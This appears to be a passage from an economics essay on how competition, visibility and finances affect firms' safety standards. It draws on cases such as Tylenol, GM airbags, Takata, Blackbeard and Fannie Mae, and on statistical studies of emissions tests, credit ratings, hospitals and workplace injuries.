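Investors expected Johnson & Johnson to lose much more than its direct costs. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (2009) puts the fall in the company's market value at about 29%, or $2.31 billion. Moore reported a drop of only about 15% in the first few days, so the larger figure probably covers a longer period or allows for a rising stock market. If the loss was $2.31 billion, the recall paid for itself if it raised the company's chance of recovering that value by at least five percentage points. In *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, Mitchell (1989) found that the stock-market losses far exceeded the direct costs, and took this as support for Klein and Leffler's theory that a valuable brand works like collateral.

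Tylenol was an unusually easy case for a careful firm, however. The deaths drew national attention, and in the company's surveys 87% of Tylenol users said the maker was not responsible for them. Even so, 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and half said the same about the tablets, which nobody had poisoned. Before the deaths, tamper-resistant packaging was almost unknown, and the company's standard was no stricter than its rivals'. Afterwards the FDA required such packaging for most over-the-counter drugs, so rivals soon had to pay for it too.

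Johnson & Johnson was slower to give up capsules, which are much easier to poison than tablets because they can be pulled apart and refilled. Capsules sold for more, and Moore noted that a lasting switch to tablets could seriously reduce the revenue of the whole painkiller market. The company brought capsules back in the new package, and in February 1986 a woman in New York died after taking two that contained cyanide, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. The company stopped selling capsules without a prescription only after her death. It had paid $100 million within a week for a highly visible recall, but took more than three years to accept the smaller, less visible loss from ending those sales.

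### Did safety fail to sell Fords?

In 1956 Ford, which was second to General Motors' Chevrolet brand, tried to interest car buyers in safety, although they were not frightened as Tylenol's customers were. Robert McNamara, then a Ford executive and later Secretary of Defense, championed the campaign. Every 1956 Ford had a steering wheel with a recessed centre. The door latches were also stronger, because passengers often flew out when doors burst open in crashes. Seat belts were a $5 option, according to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, and buyers could also pay for padding on the dashboard and sun visors.

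Ford's 1956 safety campaign has a reputation as a disaster. Henry Ford II, who ran the company, supposedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". According to The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell".

The sales record gives little support to the claim that Ford's 1956 safety campaign hurt its sales. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet in 1956 or the years that followed, and that buyers mostly ignored the campaign. Ford's 1956 sales looked weak compared with 1955, but 1955 was a record year for the whole industry. Ford also kept the safety features after the first year, although popular accounts often say it withdrew them.

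Only 20% of 1956 Fords had seat belts because, according to the car-history site Curbside Classic, Ford's supplier could not keep up with the sudden demand. Even 20% is a respectable share for an unfamiliar option in its first year.

Even a clear difference in sales would have shown little about whether buyers wanted safer cars, because Chevrolet also offered seat belts and a padded dashboard in 1956. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* notes that Chevrolet did not promote them much, so comparing the two brands mainly tests whether advertising safety sold cars.

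It isn't clear why Ford stopped the advertisements after a few months. Curbside Classic lists several explanations, including an often-repeated story that General Motors executives persuaded Ford that safety was an unsuitable subject for advertising. That would fit later allegations that carmakers cooperated to delay pollution controls, but it is only a story. Ford may just have had more exciting products to promote.

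The campaign seems to have cost Ford very little. In the decision rule, both D and B (the profit from visible safety) were close to zero. The industry's conclusion that safety doesn't sell probably did more harm, because a company that believes it will assume B is zero without checking. When the Department of Transportation later commissioned a study of seat belts in the years 1949 to 1956, it treated that claim as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

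### General Motors tries to sell airbags

General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, offered airbags at a substantial extra charge on some Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs in the 1974 to 1976 model years. A GM vice-president told a Senate committee in 1974 that the option would cost around $200, according to MotorBiscuit.

GM expected to sell 100,000 cars with airbags but built about 10,000, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000, including Chevrolets GM had put in company fleets as a trial. GM then dropped the option.

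An airbag protects the person who buys the car, unlike the crankcase devices that cut pollution, so B could have been large. The federal road-safety agency's study of the failure, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, drew on GM documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that buyers' fears and doubts about airbags let them dismiss the system as poor value, and that a seller would have to settle those first. Critics accused GM itself of discouraging interest in the device. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a company that doesn't want to sell something can leave buyers' doubts unanswered.

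Some of the doubts were reasonable, because nobody could yet prove that airbags saved lives. Smith reported that the airbag cars had covered more than 400 million miles, which was too few for firm statistical conclusions. A little over three people then died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so about a dozen deaths would have been normal for that distance, and chance could have moved the number by several either way. A later engineering review, *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988), found that many of the serious injuries in these cars happened in minor or moderate frontal crashes. Tests with dummies and animals indicated that the airbag could have caused such injuries if the person was too close when it inflated.

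GM also had reason to expect the government to make its rivals follow soon. A federal standard, as written in 1974, would have required all cars from the 1976 model year to protect occupants automatically, with airbags or something similar. Regulators postponed it, and GM was left selling an expensive option that its competitors did not have to match.

GM's president told the transportation secretary that the company would meet a new standard, due to take effect between 1982 and 1984, by fitting airbags to its large 1982 cars. GM withdrew the plan a few months later, according to *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who had fought GM for years and wrote to embarrass it. Nader expected other carmakers to use automatic seat belts, which many drivers would disconnect. Mercedes-Benz did plan to fit airbags to all its American cars, but Nader doubted that it could change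 this by itself, because it sold only about 50,000 a year.

The Reagan administration cancelled the standard in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not justified the cancellation, and in 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new version that took effect in stages from the 1987 model year. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, 24 years after GM first sold them to the public.

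### Autoliv and the cheaper airbag

Once every car had to have airbags, carmakers could no longer save money by leaving them out, but they could still buy cheaper ones. In the late 1990s GM had an offer from Takata, a Japanese supplier whose airbag modules were reportedly 30% cheaper than its competitors'. GM asked its main airbag supplier, the Swedish company Autoliv, to match the price, according to Autoblog (2016).

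Takata had begun to use ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound that changes with temperature and moisture, as the propellant that inflates its airbags. Scientists at its rival Autoliv took Takata's design apart and tested it. One of them, Chris Hock, recalled that the propellant in the inflator "turned it into shrapnel". Autoliv refused to copy the design and warned GM that it was dangerous, but GM bought from Takata anyway. Autoliv reportedly warned other carmakers too, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2017), an American consultancy.

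Takata could less easily afford to be careful than its competitor. *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports that after an explosion at one of its plants, Takata had to buy inflators from other companies and fly them to carmakers around the country. Takata said in a lawsuit that its American business had struggled "to maintain corporate viability". Mark Lillie, a Takata engineer, objected to ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s without success. Takata's finances may have partly prevented it from paying for a safer propellant, but GM could have paid a few dollars more per airbag and chose not to.

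The ammonium nitrate in Takata's inflators degraded over years of heat and humidity, until some burst in crashes and threw metal into the car. By February 2016 Takata's American recalls covered nearly 29 million inflators, and regulators were considering adding another 70 million to 90 million, according to Fortune (2016). By August the defect had killed at least 14 people and injured more than 100, according to Jalopnik's *Automakers Used Dangerous Takata Airbags To Save A Few Bucks Despite Warnings*, which called the recall the largest in the history of the car industry. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and Autoliv was still in business.

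Much of this story comes from *A Cheaper Airbag, and Takata's Road to a Deadly Crisis* (Tabuchi, 2016), a New York Times report that relied on former Autoliv scientists. They were speaking almost 20 years later about a competitor already in disgrace, and Autoliv had an interest in looking better than Takata. But the scientists gave specific accounts of their tests, and a Takata engineer had independently warned of the same danger.

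People also dispute whether the carmakers were Takata's victims. A Senate committee cited internal documents in which Takata officials discussed problems with data on their inflators, so the supplier had misled some of its customers. Lawyers for injured drivers replied that carmakers had known more than they admitted, though a New York Times article archived by News Sniffer points out that these lawyers also stood to gain from suing companies richer than Takata. GM argued that the defect was inconsequential in its own vehicles because its inflators were different. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rejected that argument in 2020 in *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect*.

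Theories of reputation usually assume that a seller knows more than its buyer, but GM reportedly had Autoliv's warning and engineers who could check it. The people at risk were drivers, who did not know which company had made their airbags. GM also faced the consequences of its choice only about 20 years later. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar lost in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today, so even a large recall would have counted for little in a decision made in the 1990s.

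The federal rule did not help much either, because government crash tests checked whether new airbags protected a dummy, but not what would happen to the propellant after years of humidity. Carmakers went on buying ammonium nitrate inflators long after the deaths were public. Just Auto reported in 2016 that seven carmakers were using them in that year's models. Takata said it had taken steps to protect the chemical against changes in temperature.

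### ExxonMobil leaves Blackbeard

In February 2005 a group of companies led by ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, began drilling the Blackbeard West well off the Louisiana coast, aiming for a depth of at least 32,000 feet. ExxonMobil stopped in August 2006 at 30,067 feet, where the pressure was higher than expected. By then the well had taken 18 months and cost $180 million, according to the marine-science blog Southern Fried Science. ExxonMobil owned 25% of the project, so its share was probably at least $45 million, a small sum for a company that earned nearly $40 billion in 2006.

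The blog says that ExxonMobil declared the well unsafe. Trade reports from the time, such as Oil & Gas Journal's *McMoRan reenters Blackbeard gas prospect in Gulf*, mention only excessive pressure. Excessive pressure is a safety problem because a driller that cannot control it risks a blowout, in which oil and gas rush to the surface. But a well that is too hard to control may also be too hard to finish, so the decision was probably not purely a sacrifice for safety.

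The decision disappointed investors and partners. Shares in Newfield Exploration, which owned 23% of the project, fell about 4% the next day, from $43.52 to $41.81, according to Hart Energy. Tyson (2006) reported in *Blackbeard casts doubt on ultra-deep* that the result raised doubts about very deep drilling in the area. Newfield's chief executive, David Trice, was more patient, saying in Hart Energy's *Newfield Temporarily Shuts Down Blackbeard Well* that the company would use what it had learned to find out whether a different design could test the prospect safely.

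McMoRan, a much smaller company than ExxonMobil, tested the prospect instead. It bought the prospect in 2007 as part of a $1.1 billion purchase of Newfield's properties, according to *Blackbeard may rise from the ashes* (Tyson, 2007), and went back into the same well with a different rig. *Blackbeard prospect has flank potential* (Tyson, 2008) reported that by October 2008 McMoRan had found signs of oil or gas below 32,850 feet, nearly 2,800 feet deeper than ExxonMobil had gone. McMoRan suspended work on the well in 2011, according to an unnamed insider quoted on Southern Fried Science.

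McMoRan's safe well is weak evidence that ExxonMobil had been too cautious. If the chance of a blowout had been one in ten, a company that went ahead would still have avoided one nine times out of ten. McMoRan also started with what ExxonMobil had learned about the pressure.

BP's Macondo well is the usual contrast. It blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The well was behind schedule and over budget, and a presidential commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved time and money. BP used six devices to centre the steel pipe in the well while the cement set, although its contractor's computer model called for 21. It also sent home a crew that could have tested the cement. The blowout eventually cost BP more than $60 billion.

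The contrast between ExxonMobil at Blackbeard and BP at Macondo is imperfect. BP owned 20% of Blackbeard when drilling started, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ExxonMobil group spuds ultradeep shelf well* (2005), so it had been a partner in the well that ExxonMobil abandoned. Blackbeard stood in 70 feet of water and Macondo in about 5,000, which made Macondo far harder to seal. The decisions also differed, since ExxonMobil had a single warning that was hard to ignore, while BP made a series of small choices that each looked tolerable on its own.

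The decision rule easily explains ExxonMobil's choice. Buyers of petrol don't know which wells it came from, so B was zero. But D was close to zero too, because a rival that found gas at Blackbeard would not have taken any of ExxonMobil's customers. Unlike the harm from an airbag, the harm from a blowout would have come within weeks, and it would have been clear who was responsible. ExxonMobil had paid billions of dollars after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, so its managers had a good idea of how large L could be.

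### Fannie Mae's choice in 2005

At Fannie Mae the risk was financial, and a lower standard threatened savings and homes instead of lives. The private, government-chartered company bought mortgages from lenders and, for a fee, guaranteed investors against losses if borrowers defaulted. At its peak it was buying 40% of American mortgages, according to Duhigg's New York Times investigation, *Pressured to Take More Risk, Fannie Hit a Tipping Point*. Its equivalent of a safety standard was the evidence it required of a borrower's ability to repay.

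Wall Street banks then began to buy riskier loans and sell them on without Fannie Mae. In one year, Duhigg reports, the company lost 56% of its loan-reselling business to them and other competitors. Daniel Mudd became chief executive in 2004, and soon afterward Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, reportedly told him, "You're becoming irrelevant." Countrywide was Fannie Mae's largest supplier of loans, and Mozilo threatened to take more business elsewhere unless the company bought its riskier ones. By early 2005, the combined share of new mortgages held by Fannie Mae and the other government-sponsored lenders had fallen to a record low of 27%, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSEs Continue to Lose Market Share*.

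In June 2005 Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family mortgage business, gave a presentation telling senior colleagues they had "two stark choices": stay the course, or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would protect the quality of the company's loans, but it would reduce revenue and market share and damage relations with important customers. Following the market would mean higher losses and "increased exposure to unknown risks", according to *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (Waxman, 2008), which quotes the presentation. Lund recommended staying the course for the time being while building the ability to compete in riskier loans.

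The board agreed, but the company did not keep to the decision for long. *All In*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, found that Fannie Mae was buying more risky loans by that September. Early the next year the board approved a plan to "increase our penetration into subprime", the market for loans to the riskiest borrowers. In its list of priorities, Fannie Mae (2006) aimed for more than 25% of the market in securities backed by home loans, "consistent with financial & risk guidelines". It also charged less for guaranteeing risky loans than its own models recommended, and a senior vice-president told the commission that this was to gain market share.

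Fannie Mae took on at least $270 billion of risky loans from 2005 to 2008, according to Duhigg, over three times as much as in its entire previous history. Yet in 2007 Lund told investors that the company's prospects had improved because it had stayed away from subprime, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Provides 10-K Target Dates*. Part of the explanation is that Fannie Mae counted a loan as subprime only if the lender, or a division of the lender, specialized in such loans.

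By mid-2007 it was clear that millions of borrowers would default. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and committed up to $200 billion to it and its sister company, Freddie Mac. The regulator, FHFA (2008), found Fannie Mae to be in an "unsafe or unsound condition".

Peter Wallison, who dissented from the commission's report, blamed government targets for lending to people on lower incomes. Mudd also complained about the targets in later testimony. Waxman, a Democratic committee chairman, replied that most of the credit losses came from "Alt-A" loans, many of which lacked full proof of income and so did not count towards the targets. Congress did press Fannie Mae to lend more to poorer households, but the June 2005 presentation described riskier loans as a "revenue opportunity", so Waxman has the better evidence, at least for that debate.

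If Fannie Mae had held its standards, it would probably have regained its market share without buying the risky loans, because its private competitors disappeared within about two years. Mudd later testified that "virtually every other investor fled the market", according to DS News, and that the government-sponsored companies had to take their place. Fannie Mae might still have needed a rescue. Alt-A loans caused only half of the credit losses on its guarantees in the middle of 2008, according to National Mortgage News, and the rest came from other lending. Mudd argued that a company of its kind could not survive a 30% national fall in house prices over several years.

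However, nobody in 2005 could have told Mudd that the wait would last two years, and many people were demanding that it end sooner. One investor shouted at a Fannie Mae executive, "Your job is to make me money!" The company was still making billions in profit and could have lived with a smaller market share for much longer than two years. Its managers gave up because they were losing customers and investors.

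### Visibility, waiting and survival

| Firm | Did buyers see the difference? | How long was the wait? | Could the firm survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Yes, almost everyone | About a year for most of its share | Yes, thanks to a large parent company |
| Ford, 1956 | They saw it and mostly ignored it | 12 years, until seat belts became standard in 1968 | Yes, with little effect on sales |
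| General Motors, 1974 | Few were willing to pay for it | 24 years, until airbags became compulsory | Yes, but it stopped after three model years |
| Autoliv, late 1990s | GM had a warning, but drivers had none | More than a decade | Yes, though it lost business with GM |
| ExxonMobil, 2006 | No | None, because it lost no customers | Yes |
| Fannie Mae, 2005 | Lenders did, and preferred looser rules | About two years | Probably, but it gave up within months |

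Only Johnson & Johnson recovered its costs through its customers. GM's airbags and Ford's seat belts were also visible, but they guarded against remote dangers that buyers thought little about. Autoliv's and Fannie Mae's buyers were better informed, but could pass the risk on to others. Countrywide did not have to hold the loans it sold, and GM's managers did not expect to be hurt themselves if an inflator burst. So a firm can recover the cost of safety through its customers only if the safety is visible to them and they would suffer without it.

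Running out of money was not the main danger for these firms, except perhaps Fannie Mae once house prices fell. GM abandoned its airbags and Fannie Mae abandoned its lending standards while both could still afford to keep them, for much the same reason that Boeing declined to pay for simulator training on the 737 MAX. In 2006, Fannie Mae's chief risk officer warned Mudd about a "pattern emerging of inadequate regard for the control process". He left in a reorganization two years later.

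The firms that held to a stricter standard longest relied on other sales. Autoliv could refuse to copy Takata's inflator for GM because it supplied other carmakers, and Johnson & Johnson owned 149 companies. A supplier whose only customer was GM would have had to copy the inflator or close. Firms that close this way rarely appear in the historical record, and neither do firms that lose business by refusing to sell something that turns out to be harmless.

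## What do statistical studies say about competition and safety?

Statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of firms, both safe and unsafe, so they are less prone to selection bias than case histories. They mostly measure routine harm, such as workplace injuries or deaths after heart attacks, and provide little evidence about rare disasters like the 737 MAX crashes.

### Do more rivals lower standards?

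New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, which private garages carry out at a fixed price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage.

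Each extra competitor raised a car's chance of passing by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means a garage passes about one more of every 100 cars that should fail. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Busy areas might have better-maintained cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The rules let cars from model year 2000 or earlier pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars with only one, so older cars are easier to pass dishonestly. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient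 when there were more garages nearby. The evidence of fraud is indirect because nobody watched the mechanics, but both patterns are hard to explain innocently.

New garages reacted to competitors about four times as strongly as established garages did. Most new garages closed within two years, and they could not offer an introductory discount, so leniency was one of the few ways they could win customers.

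Credit ratings provide a similar test that involves market leaders. A rating agency estimates how likely a company is to default on its bonds. The company pays for the rating and wants it to be high, while investors use it for free and want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses those differences to study how the two leaders responded.

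Where Fitch gained more market share, the leaders' ratings rose and became a worse guide to bond prices. Becker and Milbourn also found that S&P's ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was large.

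Fitch may have chosen industries in which companies were already hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn found no sign of this, since accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere. They also repeated the analysis using the growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the evidence, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The finding is therefore suggestive but contested.

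Becker and Milbourn explained their results with Klein and Leffler's theory that the prospect of future profits keeps a firm honest. They warned against applying the results everywhere. For example, competition seems to make stock analysts more accurate, but investors pay for analysts' work indirectly and can soon check their forecasts, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years.

Some evidence links competition to better safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Misconduct also hurt a firm's later sales significantly only if the firm had strong competitors. That makes sense, because customers can punish a firm only if they can buy elsewhere, which airlines could hardly do after the 737 MAX crashes.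 The study shows a correlation, though, and firms in competitive industries may differ in other ways that affect injuries.

Theory also allows for both results. Thanassoulis (2022) modelled markets with many small competing firms and concluded that such markets are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

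### Why did hospital competition cost lives in the 1990s and save them later?

The English National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, under different rules. In 1991 the government separated the buyers of hospital care from the hospitals, which then competed for contracts. The buyers were local health authorities and some family doctors. They negotiated over price, which mattered to them because their budgets were limited, but they knew very little about clinical quality, since the government did not publish hospital death rates until 1999.

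Propper, Burgess and Green (2004), in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared death rates after heart attacks at hospitals with more and fewer potential competitors, using data from 1995 to 1998. Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates. The effect was small. They estimated that moving from an area with fairly little competition to one with a lot raised the death rate by about a fifth of its normal spread between hospitals. Competition may not be the cause, because hospitals cluster in inner cities, where people are often poorer and sicker. The researchers controlled for this, but a snapshot of different places can't rule it out.

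*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) had a better design. It followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, a period in which the government first promoted competition, then played it down from 1996 and actively discouraged it after 1997. If competition raised death rates, the gap between the most and least competitive areas should have widened and then narrowed. The gap was largest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Hospitals with more competitors also shortened their waiting times, which buyers could see, apparently by shifting effort away from aspects of care that buyers couldn't observe. Propper and colleagues noted that overall quality could still have risen if hospitals improved the services for which patients had more choice, since heart-attack patients do not shop around.

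In 2006 the government tried again. It gave patients a choice of several hospitals for planned treatment and a website for comparing waiting times, and it later published more information about quality. It also set a fixed price for each type of treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011; published in a journal in 2013) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the reform. Death rates had been higher where hospitals had more competitors, but after the reform they were lower there. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports a gap of 2.3 percentage points in heart-attack survival between the hospitals with the most and the least competition. Spending did not rise noticeably, and the researchers valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

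A simple model can show why the result might have reversed. Suppose a hospital spends s per patient on quality, k on everything else, and receives a price P. Let E_s be the percentage rise in patients when it spends 1% more on quality, and E_P the percentage fall when it raises its price by 1%. Spending 1% more on quality costs s/100 per existing patient and attracts E_s% more patients, each of whom brings in a margin of P − k − s. The hospital stops adding quality when the cost equals the gain:

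s = (P − k − s) × E_s

If the hospital can also choose its price, the most profitable margin is P / E_P. Substituting this gives

s / P = E_s / E_P

This is a version of a formula that the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published in 1954. If buyers become more sensitive to price (E_P) and only slightly more sensitive to quality (E_s), the hospital spends a smaller share of its price on quality. But if the government fixes the price, E_P no longer affects the hospital's choice, and any rise in E_s increases spending on quality.

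In this hypothetical example, k is 900. More competition raises E_P from 2 to 4 and E_s from 0.2 to 0.3.

| | Price before | Quality spending before | Price after | Quality spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chooses its price | 2,250 | 225 | 1,333 | 100 |
| Government fixes the price | 2,250 | 225 | 2,250 | about 312 |

The same increase in competition cuts quality spending by more than half when the hospital sets its own price and raises it by more than a third when the price is fixed. If the hospital sets its price, E_s would have to triple to 0.6 to keep quality spending at 225. If buyers can't see quality, E_s is zero and a profit-seeking hospital spends nothing on it under either system. So competition helps quality most where buyers can judge it and can't trade it for a lower price.

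The English evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. The 2006 reform fixed prices, improved information and let patients choose, all at about the same time. Heart-attack patients also rarely choose their hospital, so competition can improve their survival only if hospitals competing for planned operations get better overall.

Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, tested the same reform using individual patient records from 2002 to 2010. Among 288,279 heart-attack patients, competition had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Among patients with broken hips, it reduced the risk of death by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 3.5%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 1.22 points. The reform may have saved lives, but the heart-attack result is less certain than the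 2.3-point gap suggests.

Competition can also lower quality when fixed prices are too low. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the 2006 reform, hospitals with more rivals did worse at planned hip and knee replacements. For a hospital with the average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.72%, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.9%. It had no effect on heart bypass surgery. By the researchers' rough calculation, hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses. In the model, a hospital paid less than its costs loses money on each extra patient. It may still provide good care because its staff want to, but it has less reason to do so when good care attracts more patients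 it must treat at a loss.

The New York garages also worked under fixed prices, and competition made their emissions tests worse. When prices are fixed, businesses compete on whatever else their customers value. The garages' customers are drivers, who want their cars to pass, rather than the people who breathe the exhaust.

| Setting | Who set the price? | What did buyers want and see? | What came with more competition? |
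|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | The state | A pass | More cars passed that should have failed |
| American corporate bond ratings | The agencies | A high rating | Higher and less informative ratings, though this is disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hospitals and buyers | Low prices and short waits | Shorter waits and more heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals, emergency care after 2006 | The government | Short waits and better care | Fewer deaths, though the size is disputed |
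| English hospitals, hip and knee replacements after 2006 | The government, probably below cost | Short waits and better care | More readmissions and longer waits |

Newer studies, mostly of hospitals, complicate the simple contrast between fixed and negotiated prices. *Labor and Product Market Power, Endogenous Quality* (Setzler, 2025) compares American hospitals involved in nearly 150 local mergers with other hospitals from 1996 to 2022. Mergers raised prices and reduced the number of patients, and more patients died. American hospitals negotiate many of their prices with insurers, so mergers should have improved quality if price competition always harmed it. Mark Pauly and Lawton Burns's 2025 review of three decades of research also found that mergers often raise prices without improving care, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Hospital mergers don't improve quality*).

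Results from other countries are mixed. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a 2024 review, includes a study of 947 German hospitals in which competition improved survival after strokes. This fits the theory, because Germany pays hospitals by a uniform system and lets patients choose among them. *Impact of interhospital competition on mortality of patients* (2024), which covered more than 150,000 patients, found lower mortality after bowel cancer surgery where hospitals faced more competition. But *Heterogeneous effects of hospital competition on inpatient quality* (2024), which covered 561,429 patients in Sichuan, China, found no clear effect for most of the diseases it examined and higher death rates for pneumonia and chronic lung disease. The last two studies mostly compare hospitals in different places, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the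 English reforms.

### Does financial strength buy safety?

If firms cut safety because they can't afford it, those with more money should have fewer accidents. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) tested this using records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accidents with its operating profit margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines.

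Accidents are so rare that a single crash can change an airline's record for years, and bad management may make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe. Rose's study is still useful because it concerns a danger that customers face but can't easily see. It also suggests that the largest airlines' safety depended less on the previous year's profitability.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces to the accounts of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt. They also rose after unexpected drops in cash flow and fell after unexpected increases, which makes a permanent difference between careful and careless companies a less likely explanation. Higher injury rates substantially reduced a company's value, so some firms probably lacked the cash for safety measures that would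 have paid for themselves.

Debt doesn't always have this effect. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell and stayed lower after private-equity firms bought publicly traded companies, although such buyouts typically add a lot of debt. New owners may bring better management that outweighs the financial strain.

Import competition can also leave firms short of cash. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (Clay McManus and Georg Schaur, 2016) examines American factories between 1996 and 2007, when imports from China were growing quickly. Injury rates rose in the industries that competed with those imports, particularly at smaller plants. McManus and Schaur estimate that the added risk was about as bad for workers as a pay cut of 1% to 2%. Large plants may have been less affected because they had more money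 to fall back on or more to lose from inspections and lawsuits, but the results don't separate these explanations. The study also covers only a few years after each increase in imports, so it can't show whether injury rates stayed high.

The opposite happened in American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined the effects of changes in world mineral prices, which a single mine can hardly influence. Higher prices make a mine richer, but they were followed by substantially more injuries and more violations of safety rules. The likely reason is that a mine loses ore sales when it stops digging to repair a roof, and if the price of ore doubles, so does the lost revenue. In the decision rule, the safeguard's cost (C) rises along with the firm's ability to pay.

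Charles and colleagues also found that injuries fell when price changes brought a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable. So extra money buys some safety, but a boom that makes every hour of production more valuable can easily outweigh that effect. The results from mining and from Cohn and Wardlaw are therefore compatible. Profit may have improved safety at Rose's airlines because profit doesn't always come from a boom, and because a crash also frightens away passengers, whereas copper buyers don't know how many miners were hurt.

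The evidence on high prices in American hospitals is similarly mixed. *Do Higher-Priced Hospitals Deliver Higher-Quality Care?* found that admission to a hospital with prices two standard deviations higher raised spending by 53% and lowered a patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point, or 37%. But according to Healthcare Dive, the risk of death fell only in markets not dominated by a few hospitals. In concentrated markets, where patients had few alternatives, emergency patients at expensive hospitals did no better than those at cheap ones.

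### Does a protected market make banks more careful?

The longest debate about whether market power reduces risk is in banking. A bank that expects large profits for years has a strong reason to avoid failing, because it would lose its licence and those profits. Economists call the value of these future profits the bank's franchise value or charter value. Franchise value matters especially for banks because governments insure deposits. Insured savers have little reason to check whether their bank is reckless, so the bank can take large risks with money borrowed at low interest and leave the insurer with most of the loss.

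Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks had become riskier because competition eroded their franchise values and gave them less reason to be careful. For decades, state and federal rules had limited where banks could open branches and who could compete with them. Competition increased as governments relaxed those rules.

Keeley tested whether banks with more market power were safer, using data on large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s. To measure market power, he divided the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts, since investors pay more for a bank they expect to earn unusually high profits. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid less interest on large deposits that the government did not fully insure, which suggests that depositors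 with money at risk thought those banks safer. One weakness is that a well-run bank may be both valuable and safe even without much market power.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's reasoning, in which the bank chooses its own risks, leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power also charges higher interest on loans, which can change what borrowers do with the money.

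Suppose a business borrows 100 from a bank and can choose between two projects. The safer one has a 95% chance of paying 130, and the riskier one has a 70% chance of paying 137. The business keeps what is left after repaying the bank, and gets nothing if the project fails.

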